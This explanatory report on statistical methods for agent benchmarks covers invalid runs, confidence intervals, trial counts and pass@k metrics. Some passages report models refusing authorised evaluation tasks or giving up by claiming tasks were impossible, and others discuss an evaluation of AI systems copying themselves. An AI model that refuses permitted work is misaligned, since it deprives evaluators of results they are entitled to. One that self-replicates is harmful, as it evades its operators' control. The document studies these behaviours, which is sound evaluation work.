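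A run can also be invalid without crashing. UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The models came from two unnamed developers and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. Staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, then used programs and another language model to look more widely for the problems they had found.

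One model, B4, refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. These transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered the refusal in the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness treated each refusal entered there as a wrong answer and let the run continue. A count of crashes would not have included these runs, but the institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

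Other models gave up more gradually, saying that a task was impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and whenever a message had no tool call, the scaffold prompted the model to continue. These prompts used tokens and filled the transcript, which may have lowered performance further. The tools worked, since every model used each of them and malformed calls were rare. The problem was more likely a poor fit between the models and the scaffold, which different instructions might have fixed. Two models also did very little reasoning, although the evaluators had set their reasoning effort to high.

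The review didn't test whether fixing these problems would raise the scores. It does show that a model with a low pass rate may never have attempted much of the test. The institute recommends publishing the results of such checks with the scores.

Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. For a buyer it is a failure, because the work has not been done. For a safety tester, a refusal shows little about what the model could do if someone got around it, which is why METR's overseers replaced refusals in their 2023 study. By default, Inspect grades whatever a refusing agent has produced, but it can be set to treat refusals as errors. If the evaluator also drops errors, refusing the hardest tasks will raise a model's score. Reporting the refusal rate separately avoids having to choose one treatment for every reader.

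Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, and refusals are still among the most common errors. Another common error is exceeding the maximum length of a single output. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did this, but the maintainers hadn't turned on the setting that allows it longer outputs, so it isn't clear how far the model itself caused these errors.

### Leaving out whole tasks

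Sometimes a task won't run on an evaluator's machines. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions could not run on the company's infrastructure. OpenAI also reported the score with all 23 counted as failures (52.1%) and listed the omitted tasks. If GPT-4.1 had passed all 23, it would have scored 56.7%.

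This is a good way to report an omission. Another evaluator can use the list to calculate a rival's score on the same 477 tasks, and readers can see the most the omission could have changed GPT-4.1's score. The reason for leaving out a task also had nothing to do with whether GPT-4.1 passed it.

Other companies left out different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then repaired its setup and used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16. It found that leaving them out of published results for GPT-5 mini would have changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The omission could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The 16 tasks are not all impossible, since at least one agent had solved 11 of them in earlier public runs.

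Counting omitted tasks as failures lowers a high score more than a low one. With 23 tasks omitted, a score of 54.6% falls by 2.5 points and a score of 97% falls by 4.5 points. The top three models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in September 2026 scored between 96.2% and 97.0%, so a difference in which tasks ran could easily have changed their order.

### When old results need new runs

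Evaluators also have to decide what to do with finished trials when they repair a benchmark. Terminal-Bench now answers this with its version numbers, which have three parts:

| Part that changes | What the maintainers changed | What happens to old trials |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, data, tools or the agent's resources | Run again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Grade again |
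| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that shouldn't affect scores | Keep |

The reasoning is that the agent might have acted differently in a changed environment, so nobody can work out the new result from the old trial. Changing only the grader doesn't alter the agent's work. Harbor recommends citing the full version with any score.

Grading a run again takes far fewer resources than repeating it, but the harness must have saved what the grader examines. A harness that destroys each container after grading, as *MacAgentBench* does, must first copy out the relevant files. If the grader checks a running program, as in the Fudan study, saved files may not be enough.

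The rule also depends on the agent not seeing the grader's verdict during the trial. In half of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the harness showed the agent whether each submission was correct. A corrected grader would have given different feedback, which might have changed what the agent did next, so those trials would have to be run again.

Terminal-Bench puts one risky change in the third category: pinning outside software to a particular version. This is harmless if the earlier trials used the same version. If the software had already changed between trials, some of the old results come from a different environment and shouldn't be kept.

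### What to settle before the first trial

Evaluators who see the results before deciding how to handle crashed and invalid runs can favour one agent without meaning to. Before the trials begin, they should therefore write down the guaranteed and maximum resources for each task, the signs of an infrastructure failure, and how refusals will be treated. The plan should also set the number of reruns and the share of crashed trials above which the whole evaluation has to start again. Evaluators can find out which tasks to repair or leave out by first running the reference solutions on the same machines.

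No list will cover every fault, so the plan can name a person to decide whether a trial with an unlisted fault is valid. That person would decide without knowing which agent produced the trial or whether it passed.

For most tests of ability, a reasonable default is to rerun clear infrastructure failures a fixed number of times, then count any that still crash as failures and report how many there were. In the example with six crashes, suppose that when each is rerun once, two pass, three fail and one crashes again. Counting that crash as a failure gives a score of 52%. If that run had passed, the score would have been 53%.

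## How many trials are needed

Even when every trial is valid and the grader makes no mistakes, repeating the whole test would probably give a different pass rate. An agent that succeeds half the time won't always succeed in exactly five out of ten trials. The evaluator therefore needs to know how far the measured rate could be from the agent's true rate, and whether more trials would bring it closer.

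### What ten trials reveal

If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$, an agent gets exactly five successes in ten trials only 25% of the time. It gets three or fewer, or seven or more, 34% of the time.

An evaluator has to reason in the other direction, from the observed successes to $p$. The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of evaluations. The *Wilson interval* contains every value of $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ is within 1.96 standard errors (the typical size of a chance error):

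$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For seven successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89%. If the true success rate were 40%, the standard error would be 15.5 points, so a result of 70% would be 1.94 standard errors away, just inside the limit of 1.96.

Many evaluators instead calculate the standard error from the observed rate, which fails badly in small samples. If an agent succeeds in all ten trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations and found that intervals based on this standard error were too narrow even with 100 observations, when 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian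 one. For seven successes in ten, a Bayesian interval that treats all values of $p$ as equally likely beforehand is 39% to 89%, close enough to the Wilson interval that the choice hardly matters here.

Ten failures in a row also don't show that a system's success rate is close to zero. If the success rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in ten trials is $(1-p)^{10}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 26%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate. In the Fudan self-replication study, 21 of the 32 systems never succeeded in ten trials (by the paper's main count), but a system that could copy itself in 10% of attempts would have a 35% chance of failing all ten. For larger samples without a success, the bound is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials.

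Comparisons between two models are even less certain, because both success rates are uncertain. The best systems in the Fudan study succeeded in seven of ten trials and Qwen2.5-14B in three. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval of −3 to 67 percentage points for the gap. If both systems had a 50% success rate, a gap of at least four successes would appear 12% of the time. With 32 systems there are 496 pairs, so some gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

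A gap of seven successes to none is much stronger evidence. If two equally good systems had ten trials each and seven successes between them, all seven would belong to the same system only 0.3% of the time. Ten trials per system can therefore separate the top of that ranking from the bottom, but can't reliably order the systems in between.

### The same agent, tested again

Most benchmarks have many tasks, and chance differences between them partly cancel out, so researchers often try each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether one attempt per task is enough. The study combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials.

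Scores varied noticeably between rounds of 500 tasks, with a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten rounds. The standard deviation between rounds, a better measure because it doesn't grow with the number of rounds, was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two single rounds of the *same* agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, so a 2-point improvement reported from one round of each agent may be due to chance.

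Scores also vary between runs for newer, more capable agents. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of speeding up whole applications, ran recent agents three times on each task. The standard deviation of an agent's score between rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 19.3%, 19.9% and 14.2%. The ranking was more stable than the scores. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only close neighbours in the ranking swapped places.

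A benchmark average can also look steady while results on individual tasks vary from run to run. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, for 32 test points in total. They ran one agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, five times on every point. It passed 15 points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16 points.

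The researchers nevertheless call their benchmark stable, because its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. That index averages the pass rate with five scores from a model judge, and those scores varied less than the pass rate. The counts for the 32 points imply that the pass rate alone had a standard deviation of about 6 points between rounds.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

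A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same output.

In practice, a model's token probabilities change slightly between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware, how the server divides the work and how many other requests are in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can switch which one is more probable.

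The model reads its own output to produce the next token, so one different token can alter everything after it. An agent also acts on what it writes, so a different command returns different information, and two runs of the same task may solve the problem in different ways. Timing differences in the tools can also make the runs diverge.

In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had to change a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. At temperature 0, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

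Runs generally diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median point of divergence was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. The later divergence didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and lower in none, although ten rounds give only a rough estimate of it.

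Temperature 0 can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's score in that scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even if it works as intended. Suppose a model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it would always get the first kind right and the second kind wrong. Its answers would no longer vary, but its results would depend much more on which questions the test includes, and repeating the test can't average that out.

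### The variance of a benchmark average

A benchmark score depends on chance through both the result of each trial and the choice of tasks. To separate the two, suppose an evaluator draws $M$ tasks at random from a large population and gives the agent $N$ independent trials at each. The agent succeeds at task $i$ with probability $p_i$, which has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ across the population.

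Take one task first. Its observed pass rate $\hat p_i$ averages $N$ trials, each with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so its variance around $p_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)/N$. But $p_i$ also varies, because the evaluator might have drawn an easier or harder task. The law of total variance adds the two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i) = \tau^2 + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{N}.$$

The benchmark score is the average over $M$ independently drawn tasks, which divides the variance by $M$:

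$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau^2 + E[p(1-p)]/N}{M}.$$

Miller gives this decomposition for language models in general, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it for agents. More trials reduce only the second term in the numerator, while more tasks reduce both.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks in the population and 80% of the time on the rest. Then $\tau^2 = 0.3^2 = 0.09$, and $E[p(1-p)] = 0.16$ because $p(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.8$ for both kinds of task. The third column of the table shows the standard error, the square root of the variance, in percentage points. The last column includes only the error from randomness in the trials, which is the relevant error if the result only needs to apply to the tasks tested.

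| Tasks ($M$) | Trials per task ($N$) | Standard error for the population | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 3.0 | 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

With 100 tasks, the population error never falls below 3.0 points, however many trials are run. Running 400 tasks once each gives a smaller error than running 100 tasks ten times each, and requires only 40% as many trials.

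The two parts of the variance add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so a reader can bound the population error without the results for each task. The error is at least $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(MN)}$, if all tasks are equally hard, and at most $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/M}$, if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 over 445 trials, five at each of 89 tasks, so the score's standard error is between 1.8 and 4.1 percentage points.

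A common mistake is to count all $MN$ trials as if each were a separate task. In the example with 100 tasks and ten trials each, this gives a standard error of 1.6 points, whereas the correct figure is 3.3 for the population of tasks and 1.3 for the 100 tasks alone. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials each, the mistaken calculation gave 2.5 points and the correct one 7.3.

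### More trials or more tasks?

If new tasks require no extra money or effort, the population error for a fixed total number of trials is smallest when each trial uses a different task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls mainly to cover more questions.

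Agent tasks are expensive, though. Somebody has to build the environment, write the grader and check both. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, include this cost. If a new task costs $c_t$ and a trial costs $c_r$, the number of trials per task that gives the smallest error for a given budget is

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_r}}.$$

In the example above, if a task costs \$100 to produce and a trial costs \$4, $N^*$ is about 7. If the task already exists and costs nothing extra to include, it is best to include it before repeating any other task.

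Repeating trials helps less when an agent's results are consistent. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Each time, the model wrote a single answer without using tools. On 80% of the problems, all five answers passed or all five failed, so there was little random variation between trials to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%.

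Agents seem to gain more from repeated trials. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in Bjarnason and colleagues' second scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. Over 500 tasks, this implies that $E[p(1-p)]$ and $\tau^2$ are both about 0.11. Unlimited trials would then narrow the interval by roughly 30%. The difference could arise because tasks with many steps give runs more chances to diverge. However, the two studies also used different models, tasks and temperatures.

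An evaluator can't calculate any of this from one trial per task. A single failure looks the same whether the agent always fails that task or fails it half the time. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with 880 coding tasks. If repeated runs always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator has to repeat some of the tasks to learn whether they agree. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three trials per task, then spending the rest of the budget on new tasks if the pilot shows that repetition would add little.

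### When only these tasks matter

The argument for more tasks applies only when the benchmark represents a larger set of tasks. As an exception, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all public, where a candidate only needs to know those questions. A company that runs the same 32 scenarios every night to see whether an update has broken its coding assistant is in a similar position, as is a safety tester who wants to know how often an agent can complete one particular attack.

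In these cases $\tau^2$ drops out of the formula and the variance is $E[p(1-p)]/(MN)$, so enough trials can make the error as small as the evaluator likes. The Fudan study had only one task, so more trials were the only way to measure its success rates more precisely. But a thousand more trials between two containers on one server would give no evidence about copying a model across the internet.

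Repeating a benchmark and reporting the spread between rounds also measures only this kind of error. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on variation between runs alone. Those intervals are right for readers who want to know how an agent does on Terminal-Bench's own tasks, but they are too narrow for most readers, who want to know how well it handles command-line work in general.

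When the set of tasks is fixed, an evaluator can also give some tasks more trials than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a pilot to predict which tasks vary most and gives those more trials. The best number of trials for each task is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the agent's pass rate on that task, so a task that an agent passes half the time should get about 3.6 times as many trials as one it passes 98% of the time. The evaluator must still average the tasks' pass rates rather than pool all the trials, or the least predictable tasks will have too much weight in the score.

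### Using the same tasks for both agents

Most evaluations compare agents, and the difference between two agents' scores can be measured much more precisely than either score if both agents attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard selection of tasks then lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

To extend the earlier example, suppose a second agent is 5 points better on every task, with success rates of 25% and 85%. Each agent gets ten trials on each of 100 tasks. If the evaluator draws separate tasks for each agent, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, barely less than the real 5-point gap. If both agents attempt the same 100 tasks, only the trial noise remains, and the standard error falls to 1.8 points with the same number of trials.

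Real agents have different strengths, so the cancellation is seldom complete. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance between tasks of the real difference in success rates, and let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be the values of $E[p(1-p)]$ for the two agents. The variance of the measured difference is then

$$\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/N}{M}.$$

The example has $\omega^2 = 0$ because the second agent's advantage is the same everywhere.

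Wang measured these quantities for many pairs of models and found that when two models are compared on the same questions, trial noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Repetition is therefore more useful for comparing two agents than for measuring one, which is why Wang recommends it much more strongly than Zhou and colleagues do. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between a typical pair of models was about 11 points with one answer per question and without matching their results by question. Matching the results reduced it to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

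### Choosing the number of trials

The evaluator should first decide what difference would be worth detecting. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, suggest the smallest difference that would change a decision. The usual standard is then an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with a 5% chance of reporting one when the agents are equal. To meet it, the difference $\delta$ must be at least 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the number of trials per task gives

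$$N \ge \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{M\delta^2/7.85-\omega^2},$$

where 7.85 is 2.8 squared (before rounding). For the two agents above, with 100 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, the answer is ten trials.

If the second agent's advantage varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 14 points, and the trial noise stayed the same, the evaluator would need 26 trials per task. With a standard deviation of 18 points, the denominator becomes negative, which means that no number of trials would be enough and the evaluator would need more tasks.

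For a fixed set of tasks, $\omega^2$ drops out. Bjarnason and colleagues use this version to calculate how many rounds of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs. The columns use the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured between rounds:

| Difference to detect | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 rounds | 51 rounds |
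| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many rounds. Ten rounds each, as in their study, are enough to detect a 2-point difference but not a 1-point one. Larger improvements take fewer rounds to detect, which is why leaderboards with one round per agent can still identify them.

An evaluation with a single task needs far more repeated trials because there are no other tasks to average over. An evaluator needs about 90 trials of each agent to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one, and about 385 to distinguish 50% from 60%.

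Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They tested six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on this one task. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the scores from a typical pairing's runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When they compared two agents on the same model using the average of three runs each, the worse agent had the higher average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimate that reliably telling the agents apart on one model would take 39 to 113 runs of each. They based these estimates on the gaps they had observed, and warn that choosing the gap after seeing the results makes the required number of runs look smaller.

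Some methods improve an agent automatically by letting software rewrite its scaffold. Each use of such a method produces a different agent, so testing one of those agents a hundred times measures that agent well but not the method. Evaluating the method requires repeating the whole improvement process. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that, to compare two such methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, researchers would need to repeat the process 23 times for each method if the gap between them is 3.4 points, the median in nine published papers, and 181 times if the gap is 1.2 points.

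Evaluators should fix the number of trials before seeing the results. Someone who keeps adding trials until one agent is clearly ahead will find a winner too often, even between identical agents.

### When trials share a fault

All these calculations assume that trials are independent once the task is fixed. A failed reset or a shared memory limit can make them succeed or fail together, and so can a provider that stores an answer and returns it again for an identical request. If any two trials of a task have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

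$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

If the correlation between tr ​ial outcomes is 0.2, ten trials provide only as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and adding more trials can never raise that number above five.

A fault that affects every task at once is worse, because adding tasks doesn't help either. Suppose a provider's servers are slower on some days, which shifts the whole benchmark score with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the example with 100 fixed tasks and ten trials each, the standard error would be 1.3 points without this shift. If the evaluator runs all ten rounds on the same day, it rises to 2.4 points. Spreading the rounds over ten days reduces it to 1.4. If the evaluator runs both agents on each of those days, the slow days affect both, and much of the remaining error cancels in the comparison.

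Tasks can be related as well. AgentLens runs each of its 16 scenarios with two simulated users, giving 32 test points, and an agent that misunderstands a scenario may fail with both users. Counting the points as 32 independent tasks would then make the score look more precise than it is. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

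An evaluator who runs several rounds can check for faults that affect a whole round. The evaluator estimates $E[p(1-p)]$ from the results for each task, then uses the formula to predict how much the overall score should vary between rounds. If the scores vary much more than predicted, some shared factor probably affected the trials within a round. The check is weak with few rounds. In a simulation by Wang with 100 tasks and five rounds, the estimate from individual tasks was very precise, but the estimate from the spread of the five overall scores was not, so the check would detect only a large fault.

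## From several trials to one score: occasional and consistent success

An agent that succeeds in seven of ten trials has a pass rate of 70%, but that figure doesn't suit every purpose. A programmer who can check each result automatically needs only one of the ten attempts to work, while an airline needs the agent to handle the same refund correctly every time. The same ten trials can therefore produce separate scores for how often the agent succeeds, whether it succeeds at least once, and whether it succeeds every time.

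The pass rate measures how often. For the other two questions, the evaluator chooses a number of trials $k$. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Both equal $p$ when $k = 1$. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0, unless $p$ is 0 or 1.

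### Estimating both from the same trials

An evaluator doesn't know $p$, only that $c$ of $m$ trials succeeded. The standard estimates count the ways of choosing $k$ trials from the $m$:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

The pass@k estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The pass^k estimate comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced both the metric and the τ-bench benchmark.

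If an agent succeeds in seven of ten trials and $k = 3$, there are 120 ways to choose three trials. Only one choice has three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five choices have three successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%.

Cubing 0.7 gives 34.3% instead. That is the chance of drawing three successes from the ten trials if each trial is put back after it is drawn, so the same success can count up to three times. Without replacement, the chance is $\frac{7}{10}\times\frac{6}{9}\times\frac{5}{8}$, or 29.2%. The 34.3% figure would be correct if the agent's true success rate were exactly 70%, but 70% is only an estimate, and an overestimate raises the cube by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. For an agent with a true rate of 50%, the cubed pass rate from ten trials averages 16.3%, while the true pass^3 is 12.5%. The counting formula averages exactly 12.5%,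 because any three trials have a 12.5% chance of all succeeding.

For pass@k, the shortcut errs in the other direction, giving $1-0.3^3$, or 97.3%, where the counting formula gives 99.2%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that this underestimate persists even with more than $5k$ trials, though it shrinks as trials are added. A developer using the shortcut can therefore report a better score for the same model by running more trials.

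The counting formula needs at least $k$ trials, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer. With exactly $k$ trials, the formula gives each task either 0% or 100%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, reports pass^k using the shortcut $(c/m)^k$ and also mentions the unbiased form. For a task with 19 successes in 20 trials and $k = 20$, the shortcut gives 36% and the counting formula gives 0%. Neither is a good estimate for one task, but over many tasks the counting formula's errors tend to cancel, while the shortcut's consistent bias remains.

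Both formulas assume that the $m$ results come from separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that instead use the results of $m$ test cases run on a single submission. Those results do not measure how a second attempt would perform.

### What the gap between the scores reveals

To score a benchmark, evaluators estimate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the estimates. Applying the formulas to the overall pass rate gives a different result because, as Milletarì and Kundu stress, that rate is an average of success probabilities that vary from task to task.

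When Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The table compares these results with those of two imaginary agents that have the same pass rate, and with those of Devstral-2, which ran in a simpler scaffold.

| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
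| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Imaginary agent, equally likely to solve every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Imaginary agent, always or never solves each task | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview falls between the two imaginary agents. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the chance that five attempts at a typical task include both successes and failures, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2. On most of the remaining tasks, all of DeepSWE-preview's attempts fail.

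Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an "optimistic bound" on performance. The bound holds only for someone who stops at $k$ attempts, since another attempt would solve a few more tasks.

The choice of $k$ can reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes two hypothetical systems attempting three problems. The first solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the second with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%. The first system leads by 53% to 13% on one attempt. With 20 attempts per problem, it trails by 67% to 84% because it still almost never solves the hardest problem. On pass^2, it leads again, by 43% to 2.5%. An evaluator who picks $k$ after seeing the results can often determine which system wins, so $k$ should be based on how people will use the agent.

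### One success in ten as a test of a dangerous ability

Pan and colleagues counted a system as able to copy itself if it succeeded at least once in ten trials, which 11 of their 32 systems did. This rule has a sound basis, because one genuine success proves that the agent can do the task under those conditions. Ten failures don't prove that it can't. An agent with a 5% success rate passes the test 40% of the time, since $1-0.95^{10} = 0.40$, and its chance of passing grows with the number of trials:

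| True success rate | Passes with 10 trials | With 50 trials | With 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If all 32 systems had a 5% success rate, about 13 would succeed at least once in ten trials each, and about 30 would in fifty. The count of eleven out of 32 therefore depends on the number of trials, and a longer study of the same systems would probably have found more that succeed. More trials would hardly change the verdicts on the best systems, which succeeded seven times. The verdicts on systems with one success or none are doubtful, because their true rates may be the same.

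The first row of the table also describes an agent with no ability, if the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed trials. Over 100 trials, that agent has a 63% chance of at least one false pass. An evaluator who uses the one-success rule should therefore check every success by hand, which takes little time when there are few of them.

Running more trials doesn't settle what "able" means either. Because a model's output is partly random, almost any sequence of actions has some tiny chance, and nearly every agent would pass at least once given enough trials. It is better to choose a success rate that would matter and run enough trials to detect it. For example, if 59 trials all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%. That claim is weaker than "the agent can't do it", but its meaning doesn't depend on the number of trials.

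### When one success is enough

One success in several trials is the right standard when failures do little harm, the agent can try again, and someone can tell which attempt worked. Writing code that has good tests and searching for a proof that a computer can check both meet these conditions. The standard also suits a safety tester concerned about an attacker with unlimited retries. But if an agent's first clumsy attempt to copy itself would lead its operators to shut it down, the success rate on a single attempt matters more than pass@10.

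*τ-bench* proposes pass^k for work such as customer service, where users expect the same request to get the same treatment. But at a given average success rate, a more consistent agent doesn't make fewer mistakes. An agent that handles 1,000 refund requests with an average success rate of 90% will mishandle about 100 of them, whether it always fails on the same tenth of requests (a pass^5 of 90%) or fails at random (a pass^5 of 59%). The consistent agent is more valuable only if the company can find out which requests it fails on and give those to its staff. Otherwise, the average success rate is enough to measure the damage.

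Consistency matters when a single failure spoils a whole series. An agent that runs payroll correctly 95% of the time has a 54% chance of getting through a year of monthly payrolls without an error.

Errors in the testing process lower pass^k more than the other scores. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts interface errors and other system faults as failed trials. If such faults made 2% of trials fail, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^10 of 82%, but its pass@10 would still be 100%.

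Some benchmarks build one of the two standards into their main score. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had general-purpose agents control a simulated robot arm and counted a task as solved only if all three runs succeeded. GPT-6 Astra solved all five easy short tasks, such as opening a drawer, but only two of the five hard ones, which included inserting a tube and wiping up a spill. The other six agents solved none of the hard ones. Under this rule, an agent that completed every task in two of its three runs would still score zero. *γ-Scape*, by contrast, kept the best of three trials. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 12.5% under the first rule and 87.5% under the second, so scores from the two benchmarks can't be compared even roughly.

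### Princeton's measures of reliability

pass^k rewards success and consistency together. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from ability. Their twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

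The measure closest to pass^k is *outcome consistency*. In the February preprint, a task with $K$ runs, a pass rate of $\hat p$ and a sample variance of $\hat\sigma^2$ scored

$$C = 1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The intention was to compare the variation between runs with the most that an agent of that ability could show. For yes-or-no results, however, the two are always in the same proportion. Each run scores 1 or 0, so the squared deviations from $\hat p$ add up to $K\hat p(1-\hat p)$. The sample variance divides this by $K-1$, which makes the fraction $K/(K-1)$ for every task with mixed results. With five runs, $C$ is −0.25 whether the agent succeeded once, twice, three times or four times.

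Princeton University's *Methodology* page for the project explains that negative scores become 0. Tasks on which every run agrees score 1. The average over tasks is therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agree, and an agent that succeeds in four of five runs gets no more credit than one that succeeds in three. That share is easy to understand, but it falls as evaluators add runs, so they can't use it to compare studies with different numbers of runs.

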